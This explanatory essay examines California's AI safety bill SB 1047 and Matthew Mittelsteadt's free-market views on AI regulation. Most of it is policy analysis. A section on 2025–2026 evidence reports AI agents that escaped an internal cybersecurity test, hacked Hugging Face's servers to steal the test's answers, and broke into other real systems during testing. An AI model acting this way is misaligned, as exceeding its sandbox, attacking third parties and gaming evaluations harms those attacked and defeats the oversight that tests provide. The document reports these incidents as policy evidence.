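# Matthew Mittelsteadt, the Mercatus Center and the free-market case against California's SB 1047

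## What SB 1047 would have required

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Free-market critics called this kind of regulation premature, vague and costly. Matthew Mittelsteadt, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, wrote about AI regulation from that perspective. The bill changed considerably in the legislature, and many of the objections to it apply to only one version.

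SB 1047 dealt with AI models and the firms that build them, while most state AI bills that year dealt with uses of AI. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* therefore describes it as the clearest example of a "model-level" approach.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. They and Senator Scott Wiener feared that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure, and they wanted safeguards in place before that happened. Wiener also argued in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office, that the bill merely "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

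### Which models the final text covered

Nearly every duty in the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) depended on the term "covered model". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. Legislators used the number of operations as a rough measure of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be. The developer would have had to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, even if it had cheaper chips of its own. Spending on wages and data did not count towards the $100 million.

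The bill would also have covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data. The new model would have been covered only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a June hearing, that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the main threshold. It described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two computing thresholds by regulation. It could not have changed the two dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation unless the legislature passed a new law.

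### What counted as critical harm

The duties aimed at a short list of disasters, which the bill called critical harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
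- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The last item is open-ended, but the bill also made exceptions. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, if the model was part of larger software and did not materially contribute to the danger, or if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable the harm.

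### What a developer had to do

Developers would have had to meet many of the bill's requirements before they began training a model. These included cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse of the model, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning a halt to training and to every copy under the developer's control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies held by others, which mattered for open models because anyone can download them.

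The bill would also have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the developer's protections, its tests for the risk of critical harm, how those tests accounted for later modification of the model, and the conditions for shutting the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff would have been responsible for compliance. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, redacted to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and give the state Attorney General the full version on request.

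Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The general standard was "reasonable care", the precaution that the law expects of a sensible person or firm in the same position. The bill listed four factors for a court to weigh, none of them decisive alone: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated its risks. A developer also had to consider industry practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards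 and Technology, the federal standards agency, but did not have to follow either.

Other duties would have continued for as long as the model was in use. From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The Government Operations Agency had until January 2027 to issue its auditing rules, so the first audits could have taken place before the rules existed. A chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

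SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, including employees, contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks. Developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

The bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what they intended to do with it, and be able to shut down those customers' resources. This applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

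### Who would have enforced it

The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047 through civil lawsuits. If a violation on or after 1 January 2026 caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. The Attorney General could also have sought damages. For a violation that caused no harm and posed no imminent risk, such as an inadequate safety protocol, the Attorney General could have sought a court order but not these penalties.

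The Government Operations Agency would have written regulations and issued guidance, both subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The bill reserved seats for the open-source community, the AI industry, academics and specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The bill also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, which depended on money the legislature had yet to appropriate.

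### A laboratory and a start-up

For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a market cost of $150 million, would have exceeded both thresholds and been covered. The laboratory training it would have needed the protocol and shutdown capability before training, the assessment before release, and then the audits, statements and incident reports described above. If the laboratory had failed to take reasonable care and a critical harm had followed, its first penalty could have reached $15 million and a later one $45 million, not including damages.

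If a start-up spends $5 million fine-tuning this model at the laboratory's price per operation, it gets about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the fine-tuning threshold. It meets neither the compute test nor the cost test, so it is not a "developer" and needs no protocol, auditor or statement of compliance. Nathan Calvin likewise writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that a person who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning has no obligations under the bill. At this price, the start-up would have to spend about $22.5 million to reach 3 × 10^25 operations and take on a developer's duties.

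The laboratory would have been responsible for the start-up's version, according to *Guide to SB 1047* by Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who supported the bill. That was plainly the intention, but the drafting left a gap. The bill extended the laboratory's duties to "covered model derivatives", and its clause on fine-tuned derivatives mentioned only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that clause excluded a $5 million fine-tune, which was not a covered model either. The gap would still have given the laboratory little protection, because its protocol had to address the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning, and releasing the original model could itself count as materially enabling a harm. However, the laboratory would not have needed the ability to shut down a copy running on the start-up's own machines.

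### How the text changed

The bill that Wiener introduced on 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. It had no cost test. Since training grows more efficient every year, the second criterion might in time have reached models that were cheap to build.

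The February text instead required a developer to decide, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. A developer that could do so avoided most of the other duties but had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. The certificate went to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, and the division would also issue safety standards and charge fees. A court could order a model deleted after harm or an imminent threat. A "derivative model" was any modified copy, however heavily retrained, so the laboratory in the example could have remained responsible for a version whose abilities came mostly from someone else's work.

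Wiener's amendments of 5 June added the $100 million test and removed the clause on similar performance. They also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", which the February text had already used for safety protocols. The amendments specified that this phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. A fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. Wiener presented the changes as a way to spare start-ups new burdens.

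Some supporters were dismayed. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, pointed out that computing keeps getting cheaper, so $100 million buys a larger model each year and the bill's reach would shrink. He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations already cost between $70 million and $110 million, depending on the chips. At the lower price, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered.

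Later in June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection abolished the exemption for models that a developer could show to be safe (by then called the "limited duty exemption"), so every developer of a covered model carried the full duties. It replaced the 25 percent rule for fine-tuning with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, placed the Frontier Model Division under a new board, and required outside audits from 2028, a date that the final text brought forward to 2026. The committee doubted its own fine-tuning threshold. It estimated that about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) could begin to change a model's behaviour, while GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion. It asked whether the original developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had retrained it that much, and gave the regulator power to adjust the threshold.

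The last large revision came on 15 August, partly along lines that the AI company Anthropic had suggested. Calvin listed the changes, and the final text bears out the main ones:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. Its most important work went to the Government Operations Agency.
- The perjury penalty disappeared too. Certificates became "statements of compliance" to the Attorney General, although existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied.
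- "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", a standard already familiar from negligence law.
- Fine-tuning gained its $10 million floor.
- Percentage penalties now required harm or an imminent risk of it.

Objections to the perjury clause or the new agency therefore applied to the bill in July but were out of date before either house took its final vote.

### The votes

The roll calls below come from the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

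| Date (2024) | Stage | Vote | State of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 | No cost test |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 | No cost test |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 | No cost test |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 | No cost test |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8–0 | $100 million test added |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | Exemption for safe models gone |
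| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 | August amendments adopted |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 | Final |
| 29 August | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 | Final |

Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the last vote as 29–9, an early tally. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine between May and August, even as the amendments narrowed the bill. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later.

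## Mittelsteadt's views on AI regulation

Matthew Mittelsteadt trained in cybersecurity and public administration and has worked in healthcare IT. At Mercatus he was a technologist in the AI and Progress program. The Mercatus Center's *Matt Mittelsteadt* page lists his subjects there as the design of AI regulation, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and the supply of AI talent. He also edits Digital Spirits, a newsletter whose stated purpose is "Applying Classical Liberal Thought to AI Policy". He later became a research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, whose *Matt Mittelsteadt* page adds quantum computing and international trade to his interests.

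Mercatus publishes research on markets and regulation and gives policy advice based on it. In technology policy it is best known for "permissionless innovation", a phrase that Adam Thierer, then a researcher there, used as the title of a 2014 book. The principle is that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first show that it is likely to do serious harm. A precautionary approach instead requires the inventor to show that the technology is safe.

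Mittelsteadt leans the same way in his work for Mercatus, although he does not use the phrase in the three policy briefs he published there in 2024. He also asks for more from government than the phrase might suggest, including better-funded agencies and, in some areas, new laws.

### What he wrote about SB 1047

Mittelsteadt appears to have written no article about SB 1047. None of the works listed on his Mercatus page has the bill in its title, and neither do any of the posts that Digital Spirits listed from July 2024 to March 2025. He may have discussed it in interviews or on social media.

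Mittelsteadt cites SB 1047 once, in a footnote in *Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt 2024), a brief for federal policymakers dated October 2024. He lists it as an example of "pending" state legislation that treats the security of critical infrastructure as a priority, although Newsom had already vetoed the bill on 29 September. He gives no opinion of the bill there.

Elsewhere in the brief, Mittelsteadt criticises the bill without naming it. He writes that some people want developers to have their models "certified free of risk before deployment", which he calls impossible because laboratory testing has limits. He cites an article on SB 1047 that his Mercatus colleague Dean Ball published on 9 February 2024, two days after Senator Wiener introduced the bill. Ball also collaborated on the brief, so this criticism may reflect his view as much as Mittelsteadt's.

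The sentence overstates SB 1047. Even under the February text, a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still have released its model, subject to heavier duties. The final version's standard of reasonable care was even further from a guarantee of safety.

### Using the laws that already exist

Mittelsteadt generally favors regulating AI by sector. Two of his public comments, one on AI accountability and one on competition in AI and cloud services, have titles that include the phrase "urging a sectoral approach". Under this approach, the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine and telecommunications also regulate AI within them, and there is no single law for AI models.

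*Shaping the AI Revolution* gives two examples of agencies regulating AI without needing a new statute. The Food and Drug Administration applies its ordinary approval process to medical devices that contain AI, and had approved more than 900 of them by autumn 2024. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on robocalls also covers calls with AI-generated voices.

Mittelsteadt argues that policymakers should "favor regulating conduct, not AI models", because technology changes much faster than people's views about what should be illegal. Fraud, theft and murder have been crimes for centuries, whatever tools people used to commit them, but a rule written around today's AI models is likely to become outdated quickly. He also wants policymakers to spend money on making society less vulnerable to attack.

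He acknowledges that the existing system is hard to follow, because nobody has a complete list of the laws that apply to AI. He proposes that each agency review its own statutes and announce how they apply. Congress would then commission a "regulatory map" showing which agency oversees which uses, and where rules overlap, conflict or leave gaps. If an old law did not suit AI, the agency would recommend changes to Congress. The Food and Drug Administration had already proposed a more flexible process for medical software that changes after approval.

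The federal government tried the first of these steps in 2020, when an executive order told agencies to identify their powers over AI, but only 12 percent complied. Mittelsteadt blames the order's timing, just before a change of president, and its failure to make anyone responsible for carrying it out. He would put the White House budget office or another agency in charge and have Congress legislate if that failed too.

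Many others who advised the government on AI accountability also favoured sector-specific rules, but wanted additional measures. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, summarised the comments it received in *Requisites for AI Accountability*. The document paired sector-specific accountability with "Cross-Sectoral Horizontal Capacity", meaning expertise that reaches across fields, and reported good reasons to hold developers accountable, since they make critical early decisions about a model. A purely sectoral approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models. A medical regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but no single sector's regulator is an obvious choice to examine a model that might help someone build a weapon.

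### Critical infrastructure

Mittelsteadt is most open to new regulation where AI could affect power grids, water systems and pipelines. He set out his views in March 2024 in the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, a brief on federal policy that does not discuss SB 1047.

Mittelsteadt starts with past cyberattacks. In 2021 hackers locked the Colonial Pipeline's billing systems, and petrol queues and price rises followed. In 2023 an attack on 22 Danish grid operators forced companies to disconnect from the grid. These were ordinary cyberattacks, but he thinks AI could add new weaknesses. An attacker can corrupt the data used to train a model, and a flaw in a general-purpose model can carry over into the versions that others fine-tune from it. Repairs may require expensive retraining. He concludes that government action is "likely and even warranted", but leaves open whether it should be regulation.

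Mittelsteadt objects to the legal definition of critical infrastructure. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines it as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. Under a 2013 presidential directive, federal agencies divide it into 16 sectors, which include casinos, shopping centres, ride-sharing services and makers of perfume and vehicle paint. He estimates that three of these sectors account for more than half of the US economy.

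This breadth made sense for its original purpose of helping government and industry share information about threats, but it causes trouble once Congress attaches legal duties to it. In 2022, for example, Congress let the federal cybersecurity agency require organisations in all 16 sectors to report cyber incidents. Two years later the agency had still not finished the rules, and companies did not know whether they would have to report. Mittelsteadt expects the same uncertainty to be much more harmful if a law dictates how firms design or use AI, because firms would delay investment while they waited.

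He tests this on a Senate bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which its supporters considered light-touch. The bill covered AI with a significant effect on the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. Mittelsteadt points out that this could include a driverless Lyft car or software that manages cooling in a data centre.

Mittelsteadt instead proposes a much shorter list of "systemically important" infrastructure, an idea he takes from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress. To address the vagueness he objects to, he wants Congress to write the limits into law, because an agency with discretion over the list could gradually extend it. He accepts that regulation could follow once the list is short enough.

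### The cost of caution

Mittelsteadt also argues that safety rules can cause harm by keeping useful technology out of service. When the White House budget office was preparing rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, he used a public comment, the Mercatus Center's *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?*, to ask it to weigh these "opportunity costs". The office issued its final rules in spring 2024, and Mittelsteadt (2024) responded in September with *Lost in (Machine) Translation*, which uses automatic translation as a test case.

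The rules applied when an agency used live machine translation without a competent interpreter in a conversation that directly informed an official decision. The agency had to complete an extensive compliance process, and an interpreter had to keep monitoring the system after approval. Mittelsteadt counts 15 new requirements for most agencies that use AI. He thinks the rules compare machine translation with a good human interpreter, when the real alternative is often no translation at all.

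His main example is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had too few Spanish speakers, and a later investigation found that Spanish-speaking Puerto Ricans received less recovery aid than English-speakers on the mainland. He also cites the 2012 attack on Americans in Benghazi, where a lack of Arabic speakers left staff less aware of what was happening around them.

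These cases show that language gaps can be dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the rules, which came years later and allowed machine translation subject to conditions. Mittelsteadt concedes that the technology may not have been ready in 2012. His argument would be stronger if he cited a case in which an agency dropped a translation tool because of the new requirements and people suffered as a result.

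Mittelsteadt writes that rules "are always needed", but he would leave more decisions to the officials who know how an AI tool will be used. The White House would offer voluntary guidance and help agencies learn from one another, and each agency would have its own AI officer and plan. Staff would get secure tools and training, since many would use AI at work even if the rules forbade it.

### Extreme risks

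Most of the harms in these briefs are familiar, such as cyberattacks, fraud and failures of public services. SB 1047 was aimed at larger harms. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill refers to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Mittelsteadt does not discuss that possibility in any of the three briefs. He advises government not to overemphasize any one risk "without ample evidence".

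In April 2024 four senators proposed a federal plan with a purpose much closer to SB 1047's. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Bipartisan Senators Release Framework For Mitigating Extreme AI Risk* (2024), summarised it as federal oversight of frontier models to reduce biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. According to Pitt Cyber's *What We're Reading*, a federal body would have overseen evaluation and licensing, but only for "the very largest and most advanced models". SB 1047 had no licensing system, so the senators' plan went further in this respect.

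Mittelsteadt wrote a Digital Spirits post about the framework. Its title does not indicate whether he supported the plan, and his briefs do not discuss licences for frontier models. His tone, however, clearly differed from that of Jack Reed, one of the four senators, who said in his office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, "We can't wait to act." A month earlier, Mittelsteadt had warned in *Critical Risks* against a "rush to regulate", because decisions made soon after ChatGPT's release would have lasting effects.

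He more clearly favoured government research into AI risks. Congress was then considering two bills to give a permanent legal basis to a body like the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the Future of Life Institute's *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* explains. Mittelsteadt published a post on such legislation on 3 October 2024. In *Shaping the AI Revolution*, he proposed that Congress empower the institute to run surveys and studies of particular problems, such as AI-related cyber threats. He hoped that better data would reduce hype and help government respond quickly to real problems. He did not propose that the institute approve models before release.

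Evidence about one of these risks has grown since then. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to run a cyber operation. Mittelsteadt called the operation "almost entirely AI-orchestrated" in a post listed on Reletter's *Digital Spirits* page. Such an operation would have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047 only if it had caused harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

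### Applying his views to SB 1047

Mittelsteadt did not apply these arguments to the final bill himself, so how they bear on it must be inferred. He would most likely have disagreed with the idea of a covered model. SB 1047 placed duties on a developer because of the computing power and money that went into a model, before anyone had misused it, which fits poorly with his preference for regulating conduct. He would probably also have expected the threshold of 10^26 operations to become outdated, although the bill let a state agency revise it from 2027.

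His argument about testing probably also counts against the required safety assessment. Mittelsteadt believes that society learns about a technology's dangers by using it widely, and that policymakers cannot reduce harms they do not yet know about. This is persuasive for common, limited errors, like a bad translation. It is much less persuasive for a weapon that kills thousands, because society could first learn of the danger from the disaster itself. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted precautions before release for that reason. But the bill's incident reports and annual audits would have produced the kind of information about real use that he says government lacks.

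Mittelsteadt's likely view of the safety protocol is harder to infer. The protocol would have added paperwork, and he complains in *Lost in (Machine) Translation* that top-down rules reward "procedural compliance" over safety. But SB 1047 let each developer write its own protocol and choose its own tests, which is close to the delegated risk management he recommends for federal agencies. He could reasonably have approved of that flexibility while objecting to the audits and penalties.

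His criticism of the term "critical infrastructure" applies only in part to SB 1047. The bill's final text also defined the term broadly, as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. But while the Thune–Klobuchar bill used a similar definition to help decide which AI systems to regulate, SB 1047 used it only to help decide which disasters the bill covered, and the damage also had to be very large. A perfume maker would not have had any duties under SB 1047 just because it belonged to a critical sector.

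Mittelsteadt addressed his briefs mainly to federal policymakers and wanted Congress to set the limits of critical infrastructure, but he did not argue in any of them that federal law should override state law (pre-emption). In *Shaping the AI Revolution* he called on both state and federal governments to decide which infrastructure to protect first. His writing therefore does not support the conclusion that he opposed SB 1047 because a state had proposed it.

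## Was the bill premature, vague and costly?

The detailed free-market arguments against SB 1047 come from people other than Mittelsteadt. Dean Ball wrote the fullest version in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He attacked the first draft within days in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* and returned to the bill after the August amendments in *SB 1047 is Amended*.

### Premature

Critics who called the bill premature argued that California should have waited because the harms were hypothetical, nobody yet knew how to test a model for them, and federal bodies were already working on the problem.

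Ball relied most on the argument that the bill was premature. "I believe public policy should react to known facts," he wrote in August. He counted a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who backed the bill, as evidence, but not nearly enough. Eight California members of Congress also called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local later recalled. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thought people were confusing an ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he called the risk "significantly overstated".

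Ball wrote that if models did become too dangerous to release without extensive testing, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond. He promised to update his views in light of new evidence.

The bill's supporters did not think lawmakers should wait for that evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that AI improves and spreads faster than governments make policy, so rules written after the first concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just spent two years at OpenAI, argued in *In Support of SB 1047* that anyone who finds serious harm implausible should not mind a liability rule that matters only if harm occurs. His argument works for the liability provisions but not for the protocols and audits, which would have cost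 money even if nothing went wrong. One of his readers added that firms would copy each other's safety plans, because matching competitors is a good defence in court, and would end up with the same blind spots.

#### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ball's first premise is weaker now than when he wrote. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in effect to steal the test's answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

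Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right about reporting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's text counted a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, as a safety incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to tell the state if its models met the bill's thresholds. But the attack was not itself a critical harm, since neither news report describes deaths or damage anywhere near $500 million. It is also uncertain whether the bill would have prevented the attack. The bill required a risk assessment before release or other wider use, and these agents were still in testing, so prevention would have depended on OpenAI's own security measures and protocol.

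Criminals have also begun to use AI agents more. In early November 2026, British officials said AI was exposing software flaws much faster, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

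The NCSC gave no damage figure directly comparable to the bill's $500 million threshold, and it described many ordinary attacks rather than one disaster. In *Cyber chief* (2026), it still described AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure as a future threat, which it expected within two years.

Tests of what models can do are more worrying. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public might not get the same results. Even so, these results are the "known facts" that Ball asked for, at least on cyberattacks. They don't cover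 biological weapons, and none of this evidence includes a critical harm.

Some of this evidence also counts against the bill's design. A later California law used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below it. US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. The NCSC did not name the open models that attackers were using, but if they also fell below the threshold, SB 1047 would not have applied to their developers.

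#### Testing and the federal government

The second premise was strongest against the early drafts, which asked developers to judge a model's safety before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers could not make the safety finding without first training the model, which they could not do without the finding. The Assembly committee largely agreed and removed the exemption that depended on that finding.

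The next complaint was that good tests did not exist. Ball wrote that the bill required safety standards "that simply do not exist". Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly thought that safety protocols lacked expert consensus (*California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, 2024). The committee replied that the assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Testing has improved since, but tests go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that a model had, for the first time, completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, and by December models had solved the institute's hardest simulation. A law that named particular tests would soon have been outdated, but SB 1047 let developers choose their own.

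On the third premise, Rinehart preferred the agreements that gave the federal AI Safety Institute early access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models. Ball thought a state board with seats for weapons experts was a sign that the work belonged to the federal government. He also warned that unredacted safety protocols might contain classified information, which developers could not legally give to California. Aaronson agreed that federal rules would be better but saw almost no chance of Congress passing any soon. Two years later, Mission Local reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

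Both sides agreed in 2024 that no AI disaster had happened, but they disagreed about whether a government should wait for one, or at least for firm evidence that one is likely, before regulating. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of a later bill, describes the dilemma fairly: early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting may make mitigation impossible. The evidence from 2026 favours the bill's supporters on cyber risk. But it came from tests and smaller incidents, so it also gives some support to Ball's view that warning signs can arrive before a catastrophe.

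### Vague

Some critics said firms could not tell whether the bill covered them, and others said it did not make clear what covered firms had to do.

The complaint about coverage was right about the early text. Besides the clause on similar performance, the bill covered models that scored lower on a particular benchmark but had "similar general capability". Ball asked what they had to be similar to, and noted that small open models were regularly matching much larger ones from a year or two earlier, so a start-up could fall under the law without spending much on computing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California’s Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024) raised the same problem in May and asked legislators to strike the language. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, defended the language in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, arguing that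 companies can easily game any single named benchmark. Wiener removed the language in June, and the objection has little force against the final bill.

The complaint about the duty of reasonable care lasted longer. It rests on the idea that a firm should be able to know in advance how to comply. Courts decide what "reasonable care" means only after something has gone wrong, and AI had few settled practices for them to consult, so a developer would have to guess. Ball gave the example of "precise instructions" for a cyberattack. Users can trick nearly any model into providing some instructions, so much would depend on how a court read "precise". He feared that the result would be close to strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was.

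#### The $10 trillion precaution

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If a $1,000 fence would prevent a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 accident, the expected loss is $5,000, and leaving out the fence is negligent.

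Rinehart's article applies this to AI. If advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying the global economy, valued at $100 trillion, then P × L is $10 trillion, and the law would seem to require any effective precaution that costs less. Rinehart calls the result absurd and attributes it to writing such ideas into law.

Rinehart credits the example to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who was discussing the spring 2024 text of the bill. That text used the older standard of "reasonable assurance", and the commenter made the argument conditional on that phrase working like reasonableness in negligence law. Rinehart left out that opening condition. The final bill's "reasonable care" does come from negligence law, so the example suits the final text better than the one it was written about. Rinehart did quote the commenter's remark that the issue would not come up in court this way, because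 nobody would be left to sue.

The arithmetic is correct, but P has to be the risk that a particular precaution removes. A safety test that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent is worth 0.1 percent of $100 trillion, or $100 billion. That is still a huge sum, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 10 percent. The smallest loss covered by the bill's cyberattack clause was $500 million. A precaution that removes a 1 percent risk of that loss is worth up to $5 million, a figure that a company spending $100 million on computing could plan around. Courts would also have had trouble estimating P for a kind of accident that had never happened.

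#### Does the law already require this?

Supporters replied that developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that SB 1047 mostly clarified what that care means for frontier models, using a standard with hundreds of years of precedent. It also corrected the claim that developers had to "prove" or "guarantee" safety, which even the earlier "reasonable assurance" standard had not required. On thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point about the bill's final text.

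This reply is a strong answer to the claim that SB 1047 created a new duty that developers could not know how to meet. If "reasonable care" is too vague for AI, it is too vague in existing law as well, and Ball himself had argued in February that the harms in the bill were already illegal. But the bill would also have added state penalties and banned the release of models that still posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to apply that ban before any court had ruled on a similar case.

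The disagreement is therefore about whether courts could find enough industry practice to judge by. Published safety protocols would have helped create such practice. Ball himself said on a Lawfare podcast after the veto that transparency about safety plans was a good idea and would have helped clarify the standard.

The bill's $500 million damage threshold was also less precise than it looked. The Foundation for American Innovation cited the case of MafiaBoy, a 15-year-old who knocked Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline in 2000. Estimates of the damage run from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, depending on whether they include lost business. Those sites might not have qualified as critical infrastructure, but the same measurement problem would arise with an attack on a power company.

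### Costly

Critics argued that the bill would make AI development expensive and legally risky, and that developers would respond by building less, sharing less or leaving. They thought the safety gained would not be worth these losses, but gave little evidence of how large any of these effects would be.

#### Compliance

The California Chamber of Commerce predicted "high compliance costs" and Ball expected the regulator's fees to be "quite high", but neither gave a figure. Legislators later changed the version of the bill that included those fees. Lemley, who also gave no estimate, said that companies like Google could manage compliance but start-ups would struggle.

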